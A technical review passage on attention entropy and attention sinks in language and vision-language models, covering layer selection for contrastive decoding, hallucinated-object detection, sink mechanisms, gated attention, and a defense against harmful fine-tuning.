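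*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) replaces this rule with attention entropy. One version picks the layer with the highest entropy, on the theory that broad attention is informative. Another picks the layer with the lowest, on the theory that focused attention points to evidence. The table shows MC3 scores, in percent, for TruthfulQA questions with several true options.

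| Model | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Highest entropy | Lowest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 20.6 | 30.5 | 28.8 | 36.5 |
| LLaMA 13B | 22.4 | 32.9 | 35.4 | 34.2 |
| LLaMA 33B | 24.6 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA 65B | 24.8 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 24.6 | 31.1 | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |

The lowest-entropy rule scores much higher than the highest-entropy rule on LLaMA 7B, but slightly lower on the three larger LLaMA models. On Mistral 7B, both rules score the same as DoLa. Most of the improvement over ordinary decoding comes from contrasting layers, and the choice of layer usually adds little.

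The benefit also depends on the measure. When the model had to pick the single best answer, DoLa beat both entropy rules on every LLaMA model except 13B, where the highest-entropy rule beat DoLa. On LLaMA 33B, the highest-entropy rule scored 29.0 percent, while ordinary decoding scored 30.4 percent. When the model had to choose the factually correct continuation of a longer text, the entropy rules mostly scored within a point or two of DoLa. For LLaMA 65B on encyclopedia text, every contrastive method did worse than ordinary decoding.

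The exception on LLaMA 7B may be due more to layer depth than to entropy. DoLa chose layer 16 for more than 80 percent of tokens, while the lowest-entropy rule chose layers between 22 and 30. Always using one of those deeper layers would help test this. Sakai and colleagues also found that using the entropy of a single head raised the score to 38.4 percent. That head ranked first on three of five random samples of questions, but all five came from TruthfulQA, so it may not be the best choice on other questions.

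The entropy rules take as little as 1.15 times as long as ordinary decoding, compared with 1.24 times for DoLa. All of Sakai and colleagues' tests used multiple-choice scoring, in which the model rates answers someone else wrote, so they don't show whether choosing layers by entropy would make the model's own writing more accurate.

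## Invented objects in image descriptions

In text, attention was more diffuse for false answers mainly when the prompt contained a passage with the relevant facts. When a vision-language model describes an image, the image always provides such evidence, yet these models often mention objects that aren't there. Several groups have tested whether diffuse attention can be used to detect these invented objects.

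### How the model attends to an image

An image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each one into a vector. A small network then converts these vectors into tokens that the language model processes alongside the prompt. LLaVA-1.5, the open model in most of these experiments, uses 576 image tokens, one for each patch in a 24 by 24 grid. When the model generates the word "dog", each attention head has a row of weights covering the image tokens, the prompt and the words generated so far.

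In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked these weights in 500 descriptions by the 7-billion-parameter version. After the first two layers, words that don't name objects hardly attended to the image. Object words attended mostly to text in layers 3 to 19 and mostly to the image in layers 20 to 27, then shifted back to text.

When a model names an object that is in the image, its attention should gather on the patches that show it. But if the model mentions a microwave only because kitchens usually have one, no patch matches the word, so attention should scatter. *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical pair where attention for a real camera stays on the camera, while attention for an invented wristwatch spreads across the picture.

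### Three measures of spread

The simplest measure is the entropy of attention over image patches. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) averaged the heads in each layer and computed the Shannon entropy of the weights on the image tokens. Invented objects had higher entropy on average than real ones (p < 0.01), and their distribution had two peaks instead of one. However, a difference in averages doesn't show how well entropy would distinguish invented objects from real ones for individual words.

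This version also mixes the spread of attention with its amount, because the weights on the image tokens don't sum to 1. If the image receives a share m of the attention, and H is the entropy after rescaling that share to 1, the formula gives

D = m H − m ln m

If attention is spread evenly over 576 patches, D is 1.59 when the image receives 20 percent of the attention and 0.87 when it receives 10 percent. In Li and colleagues' data, invented objects tended to appear where image attention was low. Low image attention should lower D, so the mixing probably doesn't explain why entropy was higher for invented objects.

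Object size is a more serious problem because larger objects raise patch entropy even when attention is on the right object. Attention spread evenly over a sofa that covers 200 patches has a normalized entropy of 0.83, while attention spread evenly over a cup that covers four patches has 0.22. A flock of sheep or a large background such as the sky also raises patch entropy, even when the model identifies them correctly.

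Song, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy*, therefore measure entropy over kinds of object. A separate segmentation model labels each patch with a class, such as sofa or floor. They rescale the image attention to sum to 1, add up the share p_c that each class receives, and calculate

SAE = −(1 / ln K) Σ p_c ln p_c

where K is the number of classes. The sofa and the cup now both score 0. But if sand fills 90 percent of a beach photograph and a dog fills the rest, attention spread evenly over the whole picture scores only 0.47, although it isn't focused on anything.

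Nguyen and colleagues use the positions of the patches instead of labels. They keep the tenth of the patches with the most attention, join those that touch (including at corners), and discard very small groups as likely attention sinks. The dispersion score is

(1 − b) × H_rest

where b is the attention on the remaining groups and H_rest is the normalized entropy of the attention outside the top tenth. How attention spreads within a group doesn't matter, so the score handles moderately large objects well. A tenth of LLaVA's patches is only 58, though, so part of the 200-patch sofa would still count as background. As written, b is a share of all attention, including attention to text, so the score also falls when the model simply attends more to the image.

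### Detection results

Researchers usually test these measures on COCO, a collection of photographs with labeled objects. A detector has to separate the real objects in a model's descriptions from the invented ones. The main alternative to entropy is the amount of attention the model gives to the image. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that in layers 5 to 18 of LLaVA-1.5, this amount was higher for real objects than for invented ones.

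Song and colleagues multiply the amount of image attention by 1 − SAE and average the result over heads and middle layers. This combined score, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.766 on the smaller LLaVA-1.5, compared with 0.749 for the earlier method based on amount alone. On the 13-billion-parameter version, the AUROCs were 0.757 and 0.747. Entropy may not account for all of this small gain, because the new score also uses different layers (11 to 22 in the smaller model).

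The segmentation model already labels what is in the picture, so a developer could check directly whether an object mentioned in the description is among the labels. Song and colleagues did not include this check in their comparisons.

Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers on the dispersion scores from all layers and used GPT-4o to mark the invented objects. Their results look much better, but a trained classifier has a large advantage over a single untrained score. The table gives AUROC. "Amount" appears twice because the same method scored very differently in two of their tests.

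| Input to the classifier | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, main comparison | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Amount, combination test | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Dispersion alone | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Amount and dispersion, combination test | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

On two models, dispersion alone did better than dispersion and amount together, which suggests that the classifiers or settings differed between tests. The fairest comparison is within the combination test, where adding dispersion raised the AUROC by 1.3 to 3.9 points out of 100. This gain, like the smaller one from SAE, suggests that dispersion adds a little information to the amount of attention.

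The full detector also compares the word's vector with the vectors of the patches. It reached an AUROC of only 0.75 on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Just 6 percent of the answers in that test were wrong.

### Doubts about the pattern

In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much smaller differences when they compared average entropy for real and invented objects in every layer of two models, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra. They multiplied the differences by 1,000 to plot them because the values were so close. In some layers of Shikra, real objects had the higher entropy. The differences for individual heads were statistically significant but appeared only beyond the fifth decimal place.

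The entropy calculation may have produced these tiny differences. Yang and colleagues write that they applied a softmax to the attention matrices before computing entropy. If the matrices already contained attention weights, this second softmax would have made them almost uniform. Suppose an image with 576 patches receives 10 percent of a head's attention. After a second softmax, the entropy when all of that attention falls on one patch differs by only about 0.00001 nats from the entropy when it spreads evenly over all 576. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 instead would give 0 nats for one patch and 6.36 nats for the even spread.

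A second softmax would also make entropy fall as the amount of attention rises, because larger weights make its output slightly less flat. Yang and colleagues did find a strong negative correlation between the two, −0.85 in MiniGPT-4 and −0.88 in Shikra, using the highest weight that any head in a layer gave each patch. Their study is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the spread of attention really differs.

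Word position complicates all these comparisons because attention to the image declines as a description gets longer, and invented objects tend to come late. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,000 COCO images and found that real objects drew more image attention overall, but invented objects drew as much or more at most individual positions. Repetition also affects the comparison, since models repeat real objects more often and the first mention of any object draws more image attention. Among first mentions at the same position, the gap between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

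They studied the amount of attention, not its entropy. But both combined detectors include the amount, and no one has tested any of the three measures of spread with the word's position held fixed. A classifier that uses input from every layer could be partly learning how late in the description a word comes.

Models also invent some objects while their attention is sharp. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) describes two attention patterns for invented objects, one scattered and one concentrated on a part of the picture that resembles the invented object. In one example, the model attended mainly to a microwave and called it a television. These two patterns could explain the two peaks in Li and colleagues' entropy distribution.

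Wang and colleagues found that real and invented objects drew about the same amount of attention in layers 20 to 27, and they show examples of both in which attention was concentrated on specific regions. They then covered the most attended patches and had the model describe the picture again. About two-thirds of the invented objects disappeared from the new description, which suggests that the model had mistaken something in those patches for the object. The rest remained, and attention moved to other parts of the picture. Covering random patches would show how many invented objects disappear just because the model writes a new description.

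To find out what the model recognized in those regions, Wang and colleagues used the model's output layer to convert the vectors of the most attended patches into words. The patches for a real suitcase produced fragments such as "suit" and "lug", but those for an invented cell phone didn't produce the object's name. This check can catch a confident mistake that measuring entropy would miss.

### Changing attention while the model writes

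Song and colleagues also use their entropy score to change the model's attention. For each head and each image token i, they replace the logit aᵢ with

aᵢ + λ · SAE · Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is the average size of that token's logit across heads, ignoring its sign, and λ is a strength setting. With λ = 0.5, SAE = 0.8 and Cᵢ = 4, the addition is 1.6, which multiplies the token's weight by about five before the row is rescaled. Heads with more scattered attention get a larger boost.

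They measured the effect with CHAIR, the share of descriptions that mention at least one invented object. The table shows CHAIR, precision (the share of mentioned objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the model mentions) for LLaVA-1.5 7B, all in percent.

| Strength λ | Descriptions with invented objects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 47.9 | 75.8 | 78.1 |
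| 0.3 | 40.4 | 77.3 | 75.5 |
| 0.4 | 40.2 | 76.1 | 75.1 |
| 0.5 | 24.2 | 87.3 | 68.2 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 97.8 | 37.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 98.0 | 8.9 |

The default setting of 0.5 halves the share of descriptions with invented objects, but the model also leaves out more objects that are in the image. At 0.7, it hardly mentions any objects. Shortening the descriptions also reduces invented objects. When Song and colleagues limited the unchanged model to 64 tokens, 21.3 percent of its descriptions contained an invented object, a lower share than with their method at full length. At the same 64-token limit, their method lowered the rate to 16.4 percent.

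Leaving objects out of descriptions can't explain every improvement. On POPE, where the model only has to answer yes or no, accuracy rose from 84.7 to 88.8 percent. The researchers also used the method in a robot that uses a camera image to choose where to go, and its success rate at reaching a single target rose from 67 to 92 percent.

The method from Li and colleagues, called AFIP, doesn't use entropy to set the strength of the change. It adds three terms to each image token's logit:

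- the average size of that token's logit in the heads that respond most strongly to the image
- a penalty for disagreement among those heads
- a fraction of the token's logit from an earlier step, taken from whichever of the last eight words the head now attends to most

AFIP does not modify an attention head when the head's highest text logit exceeds its highest image logit by more than a set margin, so that the model can still finish its sentences normally.

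On LLaVA-1.5 7B, AFIP reduced the share of descriptions with invented objects from 55.4 to 16.8 percent. Most of the reduction came from the first two terms, since the share was 49.6 percent without them and 19.3 percent without the term from earlier words. Average accuracy on POPE rose from 84.9 to 87.1 percent. Li and colleagues report that the precision of descriptions rose from 74.0 to 91.3 percent, but they don't report recall. A model can have very high precision while leaving out nearly everything, as in Song and colleagues' results at λ = 0.7.

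Li and colleagues also argue theoretically that scattered attention makes a model generalize less well. The bound in their first theorem is lowest, for a given average, when all heads have weight matrices of equal combined size. But heads with equally large matrices can still attend to different places or spread their attention widely, so the theorem implies little about entropy.

Zohrabi and colleagues warn that changing a model's attention can make its descriptions less fluent and more repetitive. They leave attention unchanged and use a trained detector to choose among candidate descriptions. In their tests, this reduced invented objects more than the attention-changing methods did, without the loss of fluency.

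### Sharper attention or more attention to the image

Adding the same positive number to every image logit increases the total attention on the image but leaves its spread among the patches unchanged. Both methods mostly add positive numbers, so they can work by raising this total even if attention doesn't become sharper. Song and colleagues' method can even flatten attention, because it ignores the sign of the logits. A patch with a logit of −4 in every head, which receives little attention, gets the same boost as a patch with a logit of 4 in every head.

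Li and colleagues show examples in which attention looks more focused after the change, but neither group separated the effect of focus from the effect of the amount of attention. Song and colleagues came closest by replacing their class-based entropy with entropy over square blocks of patches. With this version, 37.4 percent of descriptions contained invented objects, compared with 24.2 percent with the class-based version. But changing the entropy score also changes the average size of the boost, and raising λ from 0.4 to 0.5 alone lowers the share by 16 points. Replacing SAE with a constant that gives the same average boost would show whether entropy contributes anything.

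Yang and colleagues compared the two directly, but their results are ambiguous. Their method blends the attention of the head that looks most at the image into the heads that look at it least, in layers chosen by a score:

α × entropy − (1 − α) × amount

For LLaVA, 20.6 percent of descriptions contained invented objects at α = 0 and 32.0 percent at α = 1. In the formula, α = 0 uses only the amount of attention, but the paper attributes the lower rate to entropy alone, so either the formula or the explanation must be wrong.

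*SAVAA* (2026) reports that uniformly increasing attention to the image removes some invented objects, leaves others and introduces new ones. In *Focus Matters* (2026), strengthening the contribution of the quarter of image patches that received the least attention generally led to more invented objects and less accurate descriptions. It therefore seems to matter which patches contribute. But the *Focus Matters* experiment changed the strength of the patches' value vectors, apparently inside the image encoder, so it doesn't test the entropy of the language model's attention.

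A direct test would vary the amount of attention on the image separately from its spread. One version of the model would add a constant to the attention logits of all image tokens, which changes only the amount. Another would lower the attention temperature among those tokens while keeping their total weight fixed, which changes only the spread. Comparing the two at the same description length and recall would show whether sharper attention itself prevents invented objects.

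## Attention sinks

Most language models give a large share of their attention to a sink, a token that carries little meaning and is usually the first one. This also makes the amount of attention hard to separate from its spread in text. Researchers can also test whether changing attention changes behavior by shrinking or removing sinks.

### Why losing the first tokens breaks a model

Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in 2023 while looking for a more efficient way to run language models on very long texts. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and this store grows with the text. One way to limit its size is to keep only the most recent tokens. According to Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Xiao's group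 found that this works until the first few tokens are dropped. Perplexity then jumps by orders of magnitude, and keeping four initial tokens in memory brings it back down.

The softmax formula may explain why a model depends on the first token even though that token may hold almost no information. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to everything else. Sinks usually have short value vectors, so attending to the first token keeps the head's output small. Without that token, softmax rescales the other weights to sum to 1, and each becomes ten times as large. The head then adds a full-sized mixture of the other tokens' value vectors, and the same thing happens in many heads at once.

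*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the highest weight in 98 percent of heads. In vision transformers, the sinks are background patches.

Researchers disagree about how much attention makes a token a sink. Under one rule in the survey, a token is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than 1,000 times the average. Because each row of attention weights sums to 1, the average total is 1, so no token can meet this threshold in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Studies that use different rules can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model has sinks, even from the same attention weights.

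### What sinks are for

The most common explanation is that sinks absorb unneeded attention. Softmax weights have to sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing, even when no earlier token is relevant. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works this way. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the begin token, which has the shortest value vector in the example, while the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore changes a token's vector a lot when the token follows an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise.

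Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also protect a model from over-mixing. Each attention layer adds a mixture of other tokens' value vectors to a token's own vector, and after many layers the vectors can become too similar to tell the tokens apart. To study this, they bound the effect of a small change in token i's initial vector on token j's vector after L layers:

‖∂vⱼ(L) / ∂vᵢ(0)‖ ≤ Cᴸ · Σ (ā₁ · ā₂ · … · ā_L)

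The sum covers every path from i to j through the layers. Each ā is the attention on one step of the path, summed over heads, plus a term for steps that stay at the same token. C is a constant that depends on the model. If a path has three steps between different tokens and a sink reduces the weight of each from 0.1 to 0.01, their product falls from 0.001 to 0.000001. The derivation does not account for how changing a word also changes the attention weights.

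In an experiment with Gemma 7B, the effect of replacing one word in a text, such as "greatest" with "best", spread much further to other tokens' vectors when the begin token was removed. Removing it also made the attention maps smoother. This fits the theory, but a model trained with a begin token may behave abnormally without one for other reasons too.

The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report both patterns, the first in the Llama 3.1 family and the second in models they trained themselves. In the largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, about 80 percent of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3.

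The two explanations are compatible, since a head that adds almost nothing to a token also mixes almost nothing into it. If sinks absorb unneeded attention, they should shrink when fewer positions need an output. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with an eight-layer transformer of about one million parameters, which had to find a value hidden in filler text. The first token received 31.6 percent of the attention when the training loss covered every position, and 4.9 percent when the loss covered only the answer. The model found the value about equally often in both cases.

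The sink also varied greatly between training runs. When the loss covered every position, the first token received 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 percent of the attention in three runs, compared with about 5 percent in all three runs where the loss covered only the answer. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. These results support a role for the objective but don't rule out one for the architecture, because all of these runs used softmax.

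### A proof and a circuit

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that softmax itself makes sinks unavoidable for one kind of task. The input starts with a begin token and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of all tokens so far except the begin token, and at every other position it has to output zero.

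If a one-layer model puts substantial weight on ordinary tokens where it should output zero, their value vectors must be close to zero, or the output would vary with their content. But the model uses the same value matrix at the trigger, where it computes the average from those vectors, so they can't all be close to zero. It therefore has to put nearly all its attention on the begin token wherever it should output zero. In the theorem, for any small ε and δ, a model with low enough error must give the begin token a weight of at least 1 − ε at every position except the trigger, with probability at least 1 − δ.

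The theorem covers only models made of attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. The error is the worst case over all inputs and positions, so the theorem doesn't apply to a model that merely does well on average. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one position. In a real transformer, an MLP or a second head might cancel an unwanted output. But small softmax models with two layers and two heads per layer still developed strong sinks when Ran-Milo trained them on the task.

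One layer with ReLU attention solves the task exactly and gives the begin token no weight. ReLU attention sets negative logits to zero and, unlike the version Hong and Lee tested, does not make the weights sum to 1, so a head can attend to nothing. This makes entropy harder to use as a measure, because a row of zeros is not a distribution and has no entropy.

The proof doesn't show how a trained model creates its sink, but *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces this in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. That model adds a fixed vector b, the query bias, to every query in a head. The logit for token j therefore includes the term b · kⱼ, which is the same whichever token is attending. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position in the text. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few very large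 entries, and the key matrices of later layers convert these into keys that point in nearly the same direction as b. The first token therefore gets a high logit from tokens at almost every position.

The test of this explanation used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, covering ordinary language, math and code. The table shows the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first token.

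| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap their unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
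| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the large entries | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns | 0.563 |

The sink depends on position, since the first token's word vector makes almost no difference. The query bias matters, but 45 percent of the attention remains without it, so other mechanisms contribute even in GPT-2. Many other models develop sinks without a query bias, and some do so without position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism produces sinks in all transformers, so a repair designed for one model may fail in another. This is consistent with the proof, because different circuits can serve the same function.

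### How a sink distorts entropy

If the first token has weight m, the entropy of the row splits into two parts:

H = −m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m) + (1 − m) H_rest

H_rest is the entropy of the other weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. The table applies this to rows over 1,000 tokens.

| Attention weights | Entropy (nats) | Entropy without first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on first token, 0.1 spread evenly over the other 999 | 1.02 | 6.91 |
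| 0.8 on first token, 0.2 spread evenly over the other 999 | 1.88 | 6.91 |
| 0.9 on first token, 0.1 on one other token | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.999 on first token, 0.001 spread evenly over the other 999 | 0.01 | 6.91 |
| One third on each of three later tokens | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The first row has slightly lower entropy than the last, which attends to only three tokens. Yet without the first token, the first row's attention is spread evenly over the other 999. The sink also hides differences in the rest of the attention. Without it, the entropies of the first and third rows differ by 6.91 nats, the largest possible difference, but with it they differ by only 0.69.

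A change in the sink's weight can have a larger effect than this. Entropy nearly doubles between the first two rows, although the remaining attention is equally even in both. Entropy may therefore predict wrong answers because it reflects the sink's share of attention, which SinkProbe, the detector by Binkowski and colleagues, measures more directly. Sinks can also bring a healthy head's entropy close to zero, so a low value is not enough to diagnose entropy collapse.

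Leaving out the first token fixes the first row but makes the fourth look completely diffuse after rescaling, even though its other 999 tokens together receive only a thousandth of the attention and probably contribute very little to the output. It is safer to report the sink's share and the entropy over the other tokens separately.

The sink may also be at a token other than the first. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter model on documents separated by an end-of-text token. When they inserted this token halfway through a text, it became the strongest sink in 91 percent of cases and drew about 20 percent of the attention. An entropy calculation that excludes only the first token would still include this sink.

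Sinks also make the effects of changing the attention temperature harder to interpret. In the first row of the table, doubling the temperature reduces the first token's weight from 0.90 to 0.09 and raises the entropy to 6.6 nats. Almost all of the increase comes from losing the sink, because the other weights were already even. Attention smoothing, which raises the temperature throughout a model to remove facts, may therefore work partly by removing sinks.

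### Removing the sink with a gate

A head would not need a sink if it could reduce its output in some other way. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, add a gate to each head:

y′ = y ⊙ σ(Wx)

Here y is the head's output for a token, x is the token's own vector, and W is a learned matrix. The function σ turns each entry of Wx into a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the matching entry of y. When these numbers are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, wherever it attends.

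The models had 15 billion parameters and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The gate reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. It also reduced massive activations, a few extremely large entries in the model's internal vectors that often accompany sinks. The table compares several versions of the gate. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K is a set of school math problems, both scored in percent.

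| Gate | First-token attention | Largest activation | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.467 | 1,053 | 6.026 | 58.8 | 52.9 |
| One value per entry of the output | 0.048 | 94 | 5.761 | 60.8 | 55.3 |
| One value per head | 0.073 | 98 | 5.792 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| Same values for all heads | 0.301 | 286 | 5.801 | 60.1 | 53.2 |
| On the value vectors instead | 0.297 | 125 | 5.820 | 59.2 | 51.3 |
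| Same values for every input | 0.364 | 471 | 5.917 | 59.0 | 52.4 |
| Values limited to 0.5–1 | 0.451 | 892 | 5.900 | 60.1 | 52.8 |

The improvement on long texts looks even more impressive, but it comes from different models, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Qiu and colleagues first trained them to handle 32,000 tokens, then extended the limit to 128,000 with YaRN, which rescales the model's representation of token positions. The next table shows scores on RULER, a set of long-text tasks that includes finding hidden facts.

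| Model | 32,000 tokens, before YaRN | 32,000 tokens, after YaRN | 128,000 tokens, after YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without gate | 79.50 | 37.94 | 31.65 |
| With gate | 79.77 | 72.88 | 58.82 |

Before the extension, the two models performed almost equally at 32,000 tokens, so the sink did not seem to impair the handling of long texts within the training range. The gated model's advantage at 128,000 tokens reflects how much better it adapted to YaRN. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relies on its sink to regulate attention, and that the sink adapts poorly when YaRN changes the position signals. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of this.

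### Losing the sink or gaining the gate

The version of the gate with values limited to 0.5–1 comes closest to separating the two. It can't switch a head off, so it leaves the sink nearly intact, yet it achieves almost half of the full gate's improvement in perplexity and more than half of its gain on MMLU. It gains nothing on GSM8K. Some of the full gate's benefit must therefore come from something other than losing the sink, while the rest could come from losing the sink or from being able to switch heads off.

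One such source is extra flexibility. The value and output matrices are both linear, so together they amount to a single, fairly restricted linear step. A gate between them makes that step nonlinear. Normalizing each head's output at the same point, with no gate and hardly any new parameters, lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.847. Adding extra query heads with as many parameters as the full gate lowered it only to 5.953.

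The gate also makes training more stable. In one comparison at a high learning rate, the ungated model diverged and the gated one trained normally. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to smaller activations, which reduce rounding errors. However, smaller activations don't require a smaller sink. The gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation by 88 percent but left the first token with 30 percent of the attention.

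Spectral analysis by Kim and colleagues shows that a gate can weaken a sink's effect even when the attention weights stay the same. When many tokens direct much of their attention to one sink, their head outputs share a component, which appears as a dominant direction across tokens. Kim and colleagues measured this direction just before and after the gate in a gated Qwen model with 1 billion parameters. After they standardized each feature, directions closely aligned with the sink kept 74 percent of their variance, while weakly aligned ones kept 94.5 percent.

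The gate evidently changes much besides the sink, and any of these other changes might help the model. In most layers, it weakened the dominant direction more than removing the sink's contribution did. Without standardization, it reduced both groups of directions to less than 5 percent of their original strength, so it wasn't selective at all.

Kim and colleagues also trained two 410-million-parameter models, one with a gate and one without, and shrank the gated model's MLPs to offset the gate's parameters. The first token received only 8.4 percent of the attention in the ungated model, yet the gate lowered perplexity from 29.5 to 28.0 and raised average accuracy on eight tests from 45.0 to 46.1 percent. The gain therefore seems more likely to come from the gate itself than from reducing attention sinks, although other sink tokens also held some attention.

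Rizwan and colleagues tried the gate in their one-million-parameter transformer. It halved the largest activations, from 74.9 to 36.2, but the first token's share of attention fell only from 31.6 to 26.1 percent, well within the variation between training runs. Attention entropy fell from 1.63 to 1.40 nats, whereas a smaller sink would normally raise it. The gates were mostly open, with an average value of 0.69 compared with 0.12 in the large model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a gate does remove the sink.

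They also argue that the sink is separate from position bias, the tendency to find facts more easily in some parts of a text than in others, but their evidence is contradictory. They write that the gated model favors the end of a long input more strongly than the ungated one. In their table of results, however, the gated model scores 35.7 percent in the first quarter of the input and 35.9 in the last, while the ungated model rises from 20.6 to 35.8. Guessing any value that appears in the input would score 25 percent, so neither model was good at the task.

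Nobody has yet separated the two explanations for the long-text result. The model whose gate stays between 0.5 and 1 has both a gate and a sink, so extending it to 128,000 tokens with YaRN would be a good start. If it then performs as well as the fully gated model, losing the sink probably doesn't explain the result.

### Sinks in diffusion language models

Removing a sink does little harm in some models even without a gate. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank tokens and fills them in over many steps. Each token can attend to tokens on either side. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, studied three of these models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All three had sinks, but in two of them the sinks often moved between steps. In LLaDA-8B they formed on punctuation, spaces and end-of-text tokens. In Dream-7B they tended to move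 from right to left as the model filled in the text.

Blocking attention to the sinks made these diffusion models only slightly worse, whereas models that write from left to right are very sensitive to it. Rulli and colleagues suggest two reasons. A diffusion model fills in only the tokens it is most certain about at each step, and it has more tokens to attend to because it can also use later ones. A different token may also become the sink when the usual one is blocked. Measuring where the attention goes after blocking would test this.

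A sink can move across the whole text without changing the entropy. A common correction in left-to-right models is to leave out the first token, but that would be wrong here whenever the sink is elsewhere, so the sink has to be located again at every step.

### Using sinks to limit harmful fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. If that data includes harmful requests with compliant answers, the model can lose its tendency to refuse. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, try to prevent this by controlling how much attention each head gives to the sink. They define a head's sink divergence as

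d = s_harmful − s_refusal

where s is the average attention that other tokens give to the sink, measured on harmful requests with either harmful answers or refusals. Training then minimizes

L + (λ/N) Σ max(0, d)

where L is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, N is the number of heads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only to heads that give the sink more attention during harmful answers than during refusals.

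In the main test, each model learned from 1,000 math examples, of which 10 percent were replaced with harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to new harmful requests, with accuracy on math problems in parentheses. The best rival is the defense with the fewest unsafe answers among the six others tested.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best rival | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
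| Llama 3 8B | 27.6 (64.7) | 14.8 (69.5) | 8.9 (68.5) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3 (77.0) | 9.5 (80.4) | 8.2 (77.1) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 (90.7) | 17.2 (90.8) | 11.3 (89.7) |

The protection depends on the learning rate. At ten times the original rate, Llama gave unsafe answers to 23.3 percent of requests and solved only 6.2 percent of the math problems, while a competing method, AsFT, resulted in 19.3 percent unsafe answers and 71.7 percent math accuracy. At a tenth of the original rate, only 1.5 percent of answers were unsafe, but math accuracy was only 19.4 percent.

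It is less clear that sinks are the reason the method works. Liu and colleagues argue that heads with positive divergence cause harmful behavior, because switching them off makes the model safer. But in the same section, they write that switching off more of these heads makes the model more harmful. These statements contradict each other, and the causal argument holds only if the first is correct.

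Surgery also reduced unsafe answers from 15.1 to 5.5 percent when the customer's data contained no harmful examples, so it must do more than stop the model from learning harmful behavior from that data. The penalty trains the model to process harmful answers and refusals differently, and a penalty on some other internal difference between them might work just as well. Applying the same penalty to attention on a randomly chosen token would test whether the effect depends on the sink.

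### Layers without softmax attention

In some new models, most layers have no attention weights from which to measure a sink or calculate entropy. Kimi K3, a hybrid model with 2.8 trillion parameters and room for one million tokens of context, has 93 layers. As Rizwan and colleagues describe it, 69 of them use linear attention and only 24 use softmax attention, with gates like those of Qiu and colleagues. The linear layers save a great deal of memory because they keep only a fixed-size state S. In a simplified version, it changes with each token t according to

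Sₜ = Dₜ Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ

where Dₜ makes older content fade, and kₜ and vₜ are the token's key and value vectors. The layer multiplies this state by the current query to produce its output. It is possible to calculate how much each earlier value vector contributes, but these contributions can be negative and don't have to sum to 1, so the entropy formula doesn't apply to them.

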